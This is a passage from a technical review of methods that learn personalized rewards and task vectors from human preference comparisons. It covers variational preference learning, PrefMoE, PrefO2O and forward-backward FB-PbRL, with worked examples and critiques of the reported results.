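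As a control, the researchers trained an ordinary reward model on the pooled answers, froze everything except its last layer, and refitted that layer for each new rater. This did no better than not adapting. If half the raters like long responses and half dislike them, the best pooled reward ignores length, so training does not favor keeping length among the features. The benefit therefore depends on knowing who gave each answer while the encoder is being trained, even though those raters' weights are of no use afterwards.

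Given ten examples in the prompt, the language models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro predicted the new raters' choices no better than chance. Both models are old, and the number of adverbs is an unusual basis for a preference, so this result is weak evidence about current models.

In the test closest to using real people, the raters were existing reward models, each trained on human preferences. The researchers used eight for UltraFeedback and ten for a second dataset, holding out one at a time. With 50 answers from the held-out rater, the shared features matched or beat the alternatives in most cases. However, the researchers had first removed the examples on which two or fewer raters disagreed with the majority, so the test concentrated on examples that raters disputed more.

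They also prove a result about how to spend a fixed number of answers. With $m$ randomly drawn raters who give $n$ answers each, the gap between a fixed model's measured loss and its true loss is, with probability $1 - \delta$, at most

$$\frac{1}{3m}\left[g + \sqrt{g^2 + 18gm\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n} + V_{\text{between}}\right)}\right], \qquad g = \ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

The loss ranges from 0 to 1. $V_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of the loss among one rater's answers, and $V_{\text{between}}$ is the variance of the average loss across raters. If these are 0.04 and 0.01, and $\delta$ is 0.05, a thousand answers from ten raters give a bound of 0.27, while a thousand raters with one answer each give 0.02. Collecting more answers per rater reduces only the error due to $V_{\text{within}}$, so with few raters some error remains however many answers each one gives.

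Each rater must answer enough questions that a poor encoder can't fit all the answers. The bound is lowest with one answer per rater, but the encoder would learn nothing from that data. Any encoder that maps the two items to different features can fit a single answer perfectly, with rater weights that point along $\phi(A) - \phi(B)$. Once each rater has answered enough questions, it is better to add raters than more questions per rater.

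### Inferring a hidden variable

Logistic regression has to be fitted again for every new person. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, train a network to replace this fitting step. The network takes one person's labelled pairs and outputs a normal distribution over a hidden vector $z$. A reward network $r(s, z)$ then uses a sample from that distribution to predict the same person's other answers. Training minimises the prediction error plus a penalty for differing from a standard normal distribution. Once a new person has answered a few questions, one pass through the network gives their $z$, with no further training. The reward can depend on $z$ in any way, while the reward-feature model allows only weighted sums.

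For control tasks, the researchers draw many values of $z$, label recorded data with the corresponding rewards, and train one policy that takes $z$ as an input, so $z$ acts as a task vector. However, comparisons don't determine the scale of the reward, so some values of $z$ produced much larger rewards than others, which disrupted training of the shared policy. To fix this, the researchers replace each state's reward with the average probability that the person would prefer that state to other states in the data. If one person's rewards for three states are 0, 1 and 2, they become 0.19, 0.5 and 0.81. Another person's rewards of 0, 10 and 20 become about 0, 0.5 and 1, so the two people's rewards now have similar ranges.

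This can also change what the agent should do. Rewards of 0, 10 and 100 also become about 0, 0.5 and 1. With the original rewards, the agent should prefer a one-in-five chance of reaching the best state, worth 20, to reaching the middle state for certain, worth 10. With the new rewards, it should choose the middle state, because the chance is worth 0.2 and the middle state is worth 0.5.

Poddar and colleagues tested variational preference learning on simulated users with different preferences. A point in a maze had to reach one of two or ten goals, a robot arm had to place a box in one of two spots, and a mobile robot had to put a bowl in one of five places. Agents trained with the shared reward model went to a wrong goal or picked one at random, while those trained with variational preference learning usually reached the right one. Asking the questions expected to reveal most about $z$ gave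 the same performance with half as many questions.

The same method worked on language, where a user answered one to four questions in the pets test and two to eight survey questions in the others:

| Artificial users | Shared reward, accuracy in percent | Variational preference learning |
|---|---|---|
| Two, who disagree about pets | 63.3 | 100 |
| Two, who value helpfulness or honesty | 49.8 | 74.8 |
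| Four, who value different qualities | 53.5 | 61.5 |

The differences partly reflect how the researchers built the data. For the users who valued different qualities, they removed pairs on which everyone agreed. If two users disagree on every pair, a shared reward can't be right more than half the time. With only two kinds of user, $z$ needs only one bit. The method still beat the shared reward when a quarter of a user's survey answers were wrong, and matched it when half were wrong and the survey carried no information.

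Barreto and colleagues reproduced the four-user test as closely as they could and got 61.6 percent with reward features, which is practically the same result. So the choice between the two approaches depends mainly on whether people's tastes are close to weighted sums and whether fitting a few weights for each person is too slow.

### Adapting a whole network

An older approach has no task vector at all. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, look for a reward network that adapts quickly to a new task, using an algorithm called model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML). With network parameters $\psi$ and answers $D_i$ from earlier task $i$, it minimises

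$$\sum_i L\big(\psi - \alpha \nabla L(\psi, D_i),\; D_i\big)$$

The inner part takes one gradient step of size $\alpha$ on a task's answers, and the outer loss measures how well the network fits that task *after* the step. The starting point may therefore fit every task poorly, as long as a few answers move it the right way. On the new task, the algorithm returns to this starting point whenever more answers arrive and adapts to all the answers so far, which worked better than continuing from the last version.

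Hejna and Sadigh trained the network on ten tasks from Meta-World, a collection of simulated manipulation tasks such as opening doors and closing windows, and tested it on six others with a scripted teacher. It solved almost all of them with one twentieth of the answers used by PEBBLE, an earlier method that learns each task from scratch. That is still a lot of answers, since PEBBLE needs 25,000 for opening a drawer, and a twentieth of that is 1,250. They also trained policies with answers from people and tried the method on a real Franka arm.

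### Reading comparisons in context

A transformer, the kind of network behind language models, can also take the comparisons as part of its input. In *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice*, Dong, He and colleagues (2026) train a policy $T(a \mid s, D)$ that chooses an action from the current state $s$ and a record of comparisons $D$. When the task changes, neither the policy's parameters nor any reward model is updated. In one version, $D$ contains a choice between two actions at each step. In the other, it contains two complete trajectories and a label for the better one.

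The second version needs very little human feedback, but it also limits the information available to the policy about the task. For a given pair of trajectories, one answer divides the possible tasks into at most two groups. Any further information must come from the trajectories themselves or from what the policy learned in training about which tasks are likely.

The simplest training method requires the best action for each training example, which is more information than a comparison provides, but the researchers also developed methods that use only comparisons. On choice problems, navigation and continuous control, they report results close to those of transformers trained with rewards. The comparisons were generated from hidden rewards, so "reward-free" means only that the algorithm doesn't receive those rewards. The new tasks came from the same distribution as the training tasks, so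 the results don't show how well the methods work on other kinds of task.

| Method | What represents the task | Effect of new answers | Answers for a new task or person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward features | Weights $w$ | Logistic regression fits $w$ | 10 to 30 |
| Variational preference learning | Hidden vector $z$ | A network computes $z$ | 1 to 8 in the language tests |
| Few-shot preference learning | All the parameters of the adapted reward network | Gradient steps change the network | Often over 1,000 |
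| In-context learning | The comparisons themselves | The policy reads them along with the state | One pair of trajectories, or one choice per step |

The last column can't be used to rank the methods, because choosing between two kinds of user takes far less information than specifying a new manipulation task. It also leaves out the earlier answers that made the small numbers possible. Meta-learning fails when there are few earlier answers, as a later test described below shows.

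### When annotators disagree

Crowdsourced datasets often mix many people's answers without using their identities. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrefMoE*, fit such data with four reward networks, called experts, and a gate that decides how much each one counts:

$$r_t(\sigma) = \sum_{k=1}^{4} g_k(\sigma)\, r_t^k(\sigma)$$

The gate's weights $g_k$ add up to 1 and depend on the whole segment. One expert might get most of the weight for segments of running and another for segments of falling. An extra loss term keeps the gate from using one expert for everything.

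The gate's input doesn't include who gave an answer, so a segment has the same score for everyone. If one owner prefers the fast clip and another the quiet one, PrefMoE must predict an even split, just as a single reward does. It can represent people who use different criteria for different kinds of clip, but not people who disagree about the same clip. It is in effect a more flexible single reward, and personalising it would require further changes.

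It works well as a single reward. Yuan and colleagues compared it with a version of the same network that has only one expert, using answers from 100 annotators for simulated walking and maze tasks and from ten for Meta-World. Over six walking tasks, the average score rose from 77.4 with one expert to 83.5, calculated from the individual results (the paper prints 84.3). Over two mazes it rose from 48.6 to 55.0, although the paper's text and table are inconsistent about which method did better on the smaller maze. On Meta-World the success rate rose from 73.4 to 74.6 percent, but the one-expert network did better at opening a door.

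PrefMoE's advantage on the walking tasks was negligible when ten annotators compared the pairs and large when 100 annotators compared the same number. PrefMoE also kept 88 percent of its score when the researchers reversed an extra 30 percent of the labels, compared with 74 percent for a single expert. Both results suggest that using several experts limits the damage from conflicting answers. But four experts have more parameters than one, and the researchers didn't test a single expert of the same total size.

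### Transferring labels to a new task

*PrefO2O* is meant to remove the last requirement, answers about the new task. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that people have some of the same preferences in many manipulation tasks, such as for a direct approach and a steady grip. They collect answers on a few source tasks and use them to automatically label pairs of segments from a target task.

1. **Encode the segments.** A small network for each task converts its states and actions to a common size, so robots with different bodies can share the rest of the encoder. The shared part processes each step, averages over the segment and outputs a vector $\phi(\sigma)$.
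2. **Model the differences.** A variational autoencoder compresses the difference $\phi(A) - \phi(B)$ into a shorter vector $e$ and learns to reconstruct it. Extra loss terms require $e$ to predict the person's answer and push its mean and spread to be the same for every source task. A reward model trains on $\phi(\sigma)$ at the same time.
3. **Start on the target task.** The encoder and reward model are the starting point for PEBBLE. The autoencoder stays frozen. As the robot acts, pairs of its segments become new vectors $e$, without labels.
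4. **Match target pairs to source pairs.** Optimal transport finds a table $T$, in which $T_{ij}$ is how strongly source pair $i$ corresponds to target pair $j$.
5. **Transfer the labels.** The source pairs vote on each target pair, with votes in proportion to $T_{ij}$. If 60 percent of the vote comes from pairs in which the first segment was better, 30 percent from pairs in which the second was better and 10 percent from ties, the target pair's label is "first", with a transport confidence of 0.6.
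6. **Weight the labels.** The method multiplies this confidence by $e^{-D/\bar D}$, where $D$ is the autoencoder's error on the target pair and $\bar D$ is its average error on source pairs. If the error is twice the average, the factor is 0.14 and the label's weight falls to 0.08. The reward model then trains on the weighted labels.

At first the method also selects mostly target pairs that resemble the source data. It adds more unusual ones as training goes on.

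The matching step uses a version of optimal transport called Gromov-Wasserstein. RAPL's version compared frames of one video directly with frames of another. Gromov-Wasserstein instead compares distances *within* each set, and minimises

$$\sum_{i,i',j,j'} \big|d(e_i, e_{i'}) - d(e'_j, e'_{j'})\big|^2 \, T_{ij}\, T_{i'j'}$$

where $e_i$ are source vectors and $e'_j$ are target vectors. Two source pairs that lie far apart should match two target pairs that lie far apart.

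Distances alone don't determine which way round the labels go. Suppose four source pairs have values of $-2$, $-1$, 1 and 2, the person preferred the first segment whenever the value was positive, and four target pairs have the same values. Matching each value to itself and matching each value to its negative both give a perfect score, because both preserve the distances, but the second reverses every label with full confidence. Such sets are likely if annotators see each pair in random order and swapping the two segments roughly reverses the sign of $e$.

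Wang and colleagues found that PrefO2O's transferred labels agreed with the true reward more often than labels from the other methods that generate them. Something other than the printed objective must therefore determine the direction in practice, perhaps uneven data or the solver's starting point. Comparing the two sets of vectors directly would be one way to remove the ambiguity, since both lie in the same space.

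### Results with no labels on the target task

Graduate students and staff who knew robotic manipulation gave 100 answers on each source task. A typical Meta-World target had three source tasks, for 300 answers in all. Targets in Robosuite (another manipulation benchmark) and targets for a simulated walking figure had two source tasks each.

The researchers compared PrefO2O with five other methods:

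- PEARL, an earlier method that transfers labels by matching raw states and actions;
- the few-shot method of Hejna and Sadigh, with the same source answers plus 100 human answers on the target task;
- RL-VLM-F, which asks a vision-language model, here GPT-4o, to compare images of the robot's behaviour;
- PEBBLE with labels computed from the target task's true reward;
- ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward.

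According to Wang and colleagues, PrefO2O beat the first three methods on every task and matched or exceeded the two with access to the true reward. The few-shot method did badly throughout, even with its extra answers. They attribute this to the method having 300 source answers instead of the roughly 10,000 in its original set-up.

In further tests, the source tasks came from one benchmark and the target task from the other, so the robots differed. PrefO2O's performance fell by 5 to 15 percentage points, while the accuracy of the labels from PEARL and RL-VLM-F fell sharply. PEARL was at a disadvantage because it assumes states and actions of a fixed size, so the researchers had to pad them with zeros. The drop for RL-VLM-F is harder to explain, since it uses no source tasks.

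On a real Kinova arm, policies trained in simulation stacked cubes in 7 of 10 trials and moved objects into a container in 6 of 10, compared with 2 and 1 for PEARL.

Among the ablations, matching raw trajectories instead of learned vectors hurt performance most consistently. Removing the autoencoder or training the three networks separately hurt less. Without the transferred reward model, learning began more slowly but often caught up. The precautions against unusual pairs made little difference on easy tasks but helped with stacking and walking, where the source tasks contain few examples of the important movements. No test kept the transferred reward model while removing the transferred labels, so it isn't clear how much the matching adds beyond the good starting point that model provides.

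### How the robot knows its goal

PrefO2O needs no human labels on the target task, but the robot still needs information about the goal. The transferred labels don't provide it, because they depend only on the source data and the target task's unlabelled segments. Suppose a door starts at 45 degrees, and one user wants it open and another wants it shut. Before training, the robot moves the same way in both cases, so the segments are the same, and so are the matches, labels, reward and policy. That policy then produces the same segments in the next round, so more practice can't separate the two tasks. Apart from random variation, the robot treats both users alike, and its success rates for opening and shutting can't add up to more than 100 percent.

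The experiments succeed, so something must supply the goal, possibly the scene. If a drawer starts fully open, the robot can do little with it except push it shut, so a general preference for reaching and moving objects may be enough. Wang and colleagues found evidence of such a preference. Of three measurable properties, the direction in the space of $e$ that separates preferred from rejected segments followed progress towards the object most closely, then the directness of the path, and smoothness only weakly. None of these properties distinguishes opening a door from shutting it.

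The observations may also reveal the goal, for instance if they include an object's target coordinates. When PrefO2O had only one source task, its results depended on which task it was, and the researchers attributed this to how closely the source and target tasks were related in meaning. Choosing window closing as the source for drawer closing passes on part of the goal without any labelling. The walking figure is harder to explain, because standing, walking and running use the same body and differ in the speed required. Unlabelled movement doesn't show which speed the user wants.

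A direct test would use pairs of opposite tasks, such as opening and shutting, with the same starting scene, observations and sources. If PrefO2O succeeded at both, some unnoticed signal would be revealing the goal. If it succeeded at only one, the result would measure how often the target task happens to match the habits learned from the sources. A few comparisons on the target task would remove the problem, since one reliable bit of information is enough to choose between opening and shutting.

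## Finding a task with comparisons in a space learned without rewards

If a robot can already open and shut a door, one reliable answer from a person is enough to determine which it should do. With forward-backward representations, an agent learns policies for a wide range of tasks in advance from reward-free data, so the user only has to find the right task vector. Yang and colleagues' method, FB-PbRL (forward-backward preference-based reinforcement learning), uses comparisons to search for that vector.

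### Predicting where a policy will go

The *successor measure* of a policy counts how often the policy will visit each state in future, with later visits counting for less:

$$M^\pi(s,a,s') = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_{t+1} = s' \mid s, a, \pi)$$

Suppose a door can be shut, ajar or open, and a policy moves it from shut to ajar to open and then holds it there. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the measure from the shut position is 0 for shut, 1 for ajar and $0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 9$ for open. To find the policy's value for any reward, multiply each count by the reward of that state and add the results:

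$$Q^\pi_r(s,a) = \sum_{s'} M^\pi(s,a,s')\, r(s')$$

A reward of 1 for an open door gives a value of 9. Changing the reward to 2 for a door that is ajar and $-1$ for one that is open gives a value of $-7$, without any new trials.

A robot has far too many states for a table of such counts. Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, describe how two encoders can replace it:

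$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s') \approx F(s,a,z) \cdot B(s')\; \rho(s')$$

The *forward* encoder $F$ describes where policy $\pi_z$ will go from the current state, the *backward* encoder $B$ describes a state it might reach, and $\rho(s')$ is that state's share of the data. If each door position makes up a third of the data, $F \cdot B$ should be 0, 3 and 27. Putting this product into the formula for the value gives

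$$Q_r(s,a) \approx F(s,a,z) \cdot z_r, \qquad z_r = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \rho}\big[B(s')\, r(s')\big]$$

A single vector $z$, the average of the backward features $B$ weighted by reward, thus represents a whole reward function. The policy $\pi_z$ chooses the action with the largest $F(s,a,z) \cdot z$. In the same space, the vector for reaching a state $g$ is $B(g)$, and the vector for imitating a recorded trajectory is the average of $B$ over its states. The length of a vector only scales the reward, so it doesn't affect the best policy.

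To train the encoders, the algorithm draws many task vectors and adjusts the predictions so that the visits predicted from the current step equal the next state plus $\gamma$ times the visits predicted from there. It improves the policy for each vector at the same time. With enough dimensions and data that cover every state, this would yield the best policy for any reward. Tirinzoni and colleagues warn that with limited data, the many policies tend to collapse into a few that do badly on the tasks people want.

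Yang and colleagues trained one such model for each simulated body using 5 million transitions from an exploration program that seeks out unfamiliar states. The task vectors had 50 or 100 coordinates.

### From the Bradley-Terry loss to a search for a vector

If the reward is known, a simple average gives its task vector. With comparisons, the derivation of Yang and colleagues needs two conditions.

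One is that the reward must be linear in the backward features, $r(s) = w \cdot B(s)$ for some weights $w$. Write $b_\sigma$ for the average of $B$ over the $k$ steps of a segment $\sigma$. The segment's return is then $k\, w \cdot b_\sigma$, and with a temperature of $k$ the Bradley-Terry formula becomes

$$P(\sigma^+ \succ \sigma^-) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w \cdot (b_{\sigma^+} - b_{\sigma^-})}}$$

To turn the weights into a task vector, put the linear reward into the formula for $z_r$:

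$$z = \mathbb{E}\big[B\,(B \cdot w)\big] = H w, \qquad H = \mathbb{E}\big[B B^\top\big]$$

The other condition is that the features are *orthonormal*. Over the data, each feature must have an average square of 1, and the product of any two different features must average 0. Then $H$ is the identity matrix, $z = w$, and the algorithm can search for the task vector directly by minimising

$$L(z) = -\log \frac{e^{z \cdot b_{\sigma^+}}}{e^{z \cdot b_{\sigma^+}} + e^{z \cdot b_{\sigma^-}}}$$

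averaged over the answers. Yang and colleagues point out that this has the same form as the loss of SimCLR, a method that learns image features by drawing matching images together and pushing others apart. It also has a simple meaning in the task space. Since $b_\sigma$ is the vector for imitating segment $\sigma$, each answer moves $z$ towards imitating the preferred clip and away from imitating the rejected one.

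For example, suppose the search starts at $z = (1, 0)$, the preferred clip lies at $(0.8, 0.6)$ and the rejected one at $(0.6, -0.8)$. The difference is $(0.2, 1.4)$, so the model gives the answer a probability of $1/(1+e^{-0.2}) \approx 0.55$. A gradient step of size 1 adds $0.45 \times (0.2, 1.4)$ and moves $z$ to $(1.09, 0.63)$. Rescaling to length 1 gives about $(0.87, 0.50)$, where the probability is 0.71. Repeating the step with this one answer would bring $z$ close to $(0.14, 0.99)$, where the probability is 0.80, the highest possible for a vector of length 1.

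The search implies a reward of $z \cdot B(s)$ for each state. This is the same formula as for shared reward features, with $z$ in place of a person's weights, but here the features come from unlabelled data and a policy already exists for every vector $z$.

### How well the conditions hold

The backward encoder in the experiments receives only the state, so the linear condition rules out tasks that depend on the action itself, such as opening a door with little motor effort. Yang and colleagues checked the condition by fitting the true rewards of 10,000 transitions with weighted sums of the features. They read the average squared errors, which were between 0.0004 and 0.058, as strong support, but such errors mean little without knowing how much the rewards vary. The smallest error was for a maze goal that the agent almost never reached. If only one state in 2,500 earned a reward of 1 and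 the rest earned 0, a model that always predicted 0 would also have an error of 0.0004.

Orthonormality matters because, without it, multiplying by $H$ can change the vector's direction. Suppose the two features are uncorrelated but the first has an average square of 4 instead of 1. A task with weights $(1, 1)$ then has the task vector $(4, 1)$, which is 31 degrees from the vector the simplified search would find. Pre-training includes a penalty that keeps $H$ near the identity. The researchers also report that every eigenvalue of $H$ stayed above 0.0001 on the Walker tasks, but this shows only that $H$ has an inverse. An algorithm could avoid the approximation by estimating $H$ from unlabelled data and multiplying the fitted weights by it.

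The loss is convex in $z$, so every local minimum would be a global one if $z$ could be any vector. The researchers also cite this convexity as a reason the search is easy, but the algorithm rescales $z$ to a fixed length after every step, which confines it to the surface of a sphere. Poor local minima can exist there because a sphere is not a convex set. For example, the midpoint between $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$ is the origin, which is not on the unit circle. Suppose the preferred clip differs from the rejected one by $(1, 0)$ in one answer, $(-1, 0)$ in another and $(0, 0.1)$ in a third. The total loss on the unit circle is lowest at $(0, 1)$, where it is 2.03. The loss at $(0, -1)$ is 2.13, but it rises with a small move in either direction, so a search that starts nearby ends at the opposite of the best task.

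The ball inside the sphere is convex, so searching all of it and rescaling only at the end would remove this problem. The problem may be rare in practice, since the researchers found no better solutions when they kept four candidate vectors instead of one.

Replacing the inner product with cosine similarity makes a less obvious change, because cosine similarity ignores the length of $b_\sigma$. The paper treats the two as equivalent because the vectors are normalised, but an average of normalised vectors usually has length below 1. Suppose $z = (1, 0)$. A clip that stays at $(0.6, 0.8)$ has an average reward of 0.6 per step and a similarity of 0.6. A clip that alternates between $(0.5, 0.87)$ and $(0.5, -0.87)$ has an average reward of 0.5 per step, but its average vector is $(0.5, 0)$, so its similarity is 1. The loss with cosine similarity would favour the second clip, even though its return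 is lower.

### Frozen search and fine-tuning

The simplest version of FB-PbRL freezes the encoders and the policy and searches only for $z$. The full version also fine-tunes all the networks during the search. It trains them on the current $z$ instead of a wide range of vectors, and the preference loss changes $B$ as well as $z$. This makes $z \cdot B(s)$ a neural network fitted to the answers, much like an ordinary reward model, although training on the unlabelled data also continues.

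Yang and colleagues tested both versions on four tasks for each of four simulated bodies, with a scripted teacher making 2,000 comparisons of 200-step clips. The table gives average returns, out of a possible 1,000, for both versions and for the best of five earlier methods on each body. The best earlier method was LiRE for Cheetah and OPRL for the other three bodies. OPRL fits a reward model and chooses which pairs of clips the teacher compares.

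| Body | Best earlier method | Frozen search | With fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 313 | 424 | 622 |
| Walker | 254 | 533 | 763 |
| Quadruped | 631 | 663 | 847 |
| PointMass | 337 | 69 | 571 |

These averages follow from the individual task results. The paper prints 344.7 for frozen search on Cheetah, which its own rows contradict.

Frozen search roughly doubled the best earlier score on Walker and narrowly led on Quadruped, but it failed on PointMass, where a point must travel to one of four rooms in a maze. Fine-tuning improved results in every environment. It also worked better than first fitting an ordinary reward network and using it to guide fine-tuning. That alternative averaged 537 on Cheetah, 601 on Walker and 714 on Quadruped. The researchers found that the reward network's predictions clustered in the middle of the range and greatly understated the difference between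 good and bad states.

Clip length had little effect. With fine-tuning, the Walker average was 776 for clips of 25 steps, compared with 763 for clips of 200. If this holds for human judges, they could watch an eighth as much footage.

### Comparisons against true rewards

Another set of tests compared FB-PbRL with methods that receive the true reward of 10,000 transitions. To match that amount of data, the scripted teacher compared 2,000 pairs drawn from 400 clips of 25 steps.

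*Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction Is a Strong Baseline for Behavioral Foundation Models* (Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues, 2026) presents one of the competing methods. It learns state features by predicting the next state's features, with a penalty that stops the features from becoming too similar, and then trains policies to maximize weighted sums of those features.

| Body | Forward-backward, true rewards | Jajoo and colleagues, true rewards | FB-PbRL with fine-tuning, comparisons |
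|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 386 | 610 | 645 |
| Walker | 720 | 622 | 699 |
| Quadruped | 562 | 613 | 826 |
| PointMass | 399 | 671 | 501 |

FB-PbRL has the best score on two bodies, but the plain forward-backward model does better on Walker, and the method of Jajoo and colleagues does better on PointMass. The evaluation also favours FB-PbRL, because only FB-PbRL trained further on each task. A fairer test would also fine-tune the other models, using true rewards. Without that test, the lead on Quadruped is stronger evidence for fine-tuning than for learning from comparisons.

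Reducing the number of pairs from 2,000 to 200 lowered the Quadruped average by only about 10 percent. On Walker, FB-PbRL scored below the plain forward-backward model even with all 2,000 pairs, and with fewer than 500 it also fell slightly below PSM, another true-reward method, which averaged 689. Performance may have dropped so little partly because the pairs overlap. Each of the 400 clips appears in ten of the 2,000 pairs on average, so many answers can be inferred from others. These tests used fine-tuning, so they don't show how many answers frozen search would need.

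The method also tolerated wrong answers fairly well. On Quadruped, in the larger test with 200-step clips, it still beat the earlier preference methods when 20 percent of the scripted teacher's labels were wrong.

### Where the data are thin

In PointMass, the agent starts in the top-left room, and most of the exploration data come from there. In the test with 200-step clips, fine-tuned FB-PbRL scored 927 for the top-left goal but 6 for the bottom-right one. Yang and colleagues attribute the poor bottom-right results to the scarcity of data near that goal and, in the smaller test, also to short clips.

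Scarce data can't be the whole explanation, because with true rewards the plain forward-backward model scored 236 for the bottom-right goal from the same recordings, compared with 51 for FB-PbRL in the smaller test. Comparisons are also weak here because if neither clip reaches the room, the answer contains no information about a reward that exists only there. A person who could name the goal, or point to one image of it, would give the agent $B(g)$ directly, without comparing clips.

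Better pre-training may help with some of the missing coverage. Jajoo and colleagues report that their features still work on narrow datasets where earlier methods fail, partly because learning them doesn't require predicting what untested policies would do. Tirinzoni and colleagues instead train their humanoid model to cover behaviour in recordings of human movement. Either idea could be combined with comparisons, since the derivation requires only that rewards are linear in some features and that a policy exists for each vector. Yang and colleagues write out the corresponding loss for one other kind of representation but do not test it.

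Yang and colleagues prove a bound on the performance lost by frozen search that, if the conditions hold, depends on the number of answers, the quality of the pre-trained model and how well the compared pairs cover the feature space. Coverage matters because if no two clips differ in noise, the answers can't show how much the user minds noise. Comparing every direction in a 100-dimensional space takes at least 100 pairs.

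In *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* by Wenhao Zhan, Masatoshi Uehara and colleagues (2023), an agent first explores to collect varied trajectories, and people compare them only afterwards. The collection doesn't depend on the task, so the same trajectories can be reused for later tasks, although each task still needs its own comparisons. The work is theoretical and proves that, when rewards are linear in known features, the approach needs less human feedback than earlier algorithms with provable guarantees.

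### Results with human answers

Most of the evidence for FB-PbRL comes from scripted teachers. People answered 100 comparisons for each of two sets of recordings of a robot hand turning a pen, and 200 for a set of a robot arm pressing a button. The scores below are success rates in percent for the button and benchmark scores for the pen. DPPO is an earlier method that trains a policy from preferences without a reward model.

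| Task | Best earlier method | FB-PbRL |
|---|---|---|
| Pen, human recordings | 76.3 (DPPO) | 70.2 |
| Pen, recordings of a policy that copies people | 75.1 (DPPO) | 89.0 |
| Button | 70.0 (LiRE) | 71.2 |

FB-PbRL clearly leads on one of the three. The pen results are also hard to interpret, because 60 percent of the answers for the human recordings and 55 percent for the others contradict the true reward. Random answers would contradict it only half the time, so these answers are slightly worse than random by the measure used for scoring, though Yang and colleagues treat the contradictions as noise that holds the method back. People may have judged something sensible that the reward ignores, but such answers can hardly explain a high score on that reward.

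Pre-training could explain the result on the pen task. The ordinary forward-backward model did badly on this task, so the researchers changed the architecture and added a term that keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour. That behaviour came from people turning the pen, or from a policy trained to copy them. The policy may therefore have learned most of the task before any comparisons were used. Repeating the experiment with shuffled labels would show how much the comparisons contributed.

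### What fine-tuning does to reuse

Frozen search is the version that fits the idea of a reusable space because it leaves the networks unchanged. Storing another task takes only 50 or 100 numbers, and switching tasks means changing the vector. However, its results are much lower than those of fine-tuning, which adds 184 points on Quadruped and 230 on Walker. Fine-tuning trains the networks around a single vector, so they may lose the ability to follow other vectors, which Yang and colleagues do not test. To be safe, a user would keep the original model and make a fine-tuned copy for each task.

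Sharing the pre-training across tasks still saves some work, though less than the word "pre-trained" suggests. For the four Walker tasks together, pre-training took 18.5 hours and fine-tuning took 50, or 12.5 per task. Fine-tuning alone therefore took longer than all of OPRL, which needed 44 hours, or 11 per task, including its reward models. But FB-PbRL overtook the strongest earlier method after about an hour of fine-tuning, so a user who could accept a lower score could stop much sooner.

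### When order matters more than exact rewards

Frozen search with comparisons scored higher than the plain forward-backward model did with true rewards, with 663 against 562 on Quadruped and 424 against 386 on Cheetah. This may be partly because its clips were longer, which gave it more data. But the usual way of computing a task vector from true rewards also has a weakness, which *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tu, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) tries to fix.

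The usual method is least squares, which picks the vector whose predicted rewards $B(s) \cdot z$ are closest to the true ones on average. If most states have low rewards, the fit concentrates on those and may get the few good states wrong. Tu and colleagues prove that the performance lost through a wrong reward estimate is at most

$$\lVert \Delta M \rVert_1 \cdot \lVert \Delta r \rVert_\infty$$

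where $\Delta r$ is the error in the reward and $\Delta M$ is the resulting change in the successor measure. A wrong reward therefore does no harm if the policy still visits the same states. For example, if an open door is worth 1 and the agent believes it is worth 0.2, with every other position worth 0, it will still open the door.

Their method adjusts the least-squares vector to raise the lowest predicted rewards among the good states and lower the highest among the rest, with a penalty for moving too far from the original predictions. With a forward-backward model, this adjustment raised the average success rate on nine navigation and manipulation tasks from 40.8 to 44.8 percent. With another representation, the rate rose from 32.6 to 45.3 percent.

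The method needs the reward of each sampled state to decide which states are good, so it does not learn from human preferences. The paper mentions preference-based learning only as one use of these models. Still, the result is encouraging for comparisons, which preserve order but lose exact amounts, because it suggests that those amounts may matter less than one would expect.

Tu and colleagues call the link between ranking and behaviour an empirical observation, not a guarantee. It can fail when outcomes are random, because the order of the rewards doesn't show which risks are worth taking. People also rank whole clips, and those rankings may not reveal how the states within the clips rank.

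Tu and colleagues also show that a larger space can make a task harder to find. In one maze, with a fixed number of labelled states, least squares succeeded 74 percent of the time with 50 dimensions and 9 percent with 500, while their method stayed at about 80 percent or above. A search based on comparisons might face the same difficulty, because each answer gives little information.

### Other ways to use unlabelled data

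OPPO, from *Beyond Reward* (Kang, Shi and colleagues, 2023), also searches for a vector that conditions a policy, but its space represents recorded trajectories. An encoder turns each trajectory into a vector, and the policy learns to reproduce the trajectory from that vector. OPPO then uses a triplet loss to move a target vector towards preferred trajectories and away from rejected ones.

In the tests by Yang and colleagues, OPPO averaged 251 on Cheetah, 247 on Walker, 569 on Quadruped and 24 on PointMass, far below fine-tuned FB-PbRL. The triplet loss accounts for little of this gap. When the researchers put a similar loss into FB-PbRL, its averages fell by 35, 47 and 93 points on Cheetah, Walker and Quadruped. A likelier cause is that OPPO's vectors stand for recorded behaviour, which its policy learns to reproduce. That helps little if the recordings come from aimless exploration and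 contain no good walking, whereas a forward-backward model can combine pieces of them into better behaviour. OPPO should be more competitive on recordings that already contain the desired behaviour.

In *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2023) introduce REED, which trains an encoder on unlabelled experience to predict what follows each state and action, then fits an ordinary reward network on top of it. REED has no task space and trains a new policy for each task. They report that it performed as well with 50 answers as existing methods did with 500 on three simulated walking and running tasks. Learning how the world changes can therefore reduce the number of answers needed, even when no policy is reused.

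### Choosing the next question

People often can't say which of two similar clips is better. CLARIFY (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) learns an embedding from the answers it already has, placing clips far apart when one is clearly preferred to the other. It then uses the embedding to choose clearer questions. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, it did slightly worse on average than OPRL on all four bodies. Those tests used a scripted teacher, so they may understate the value of questions that people find easy.

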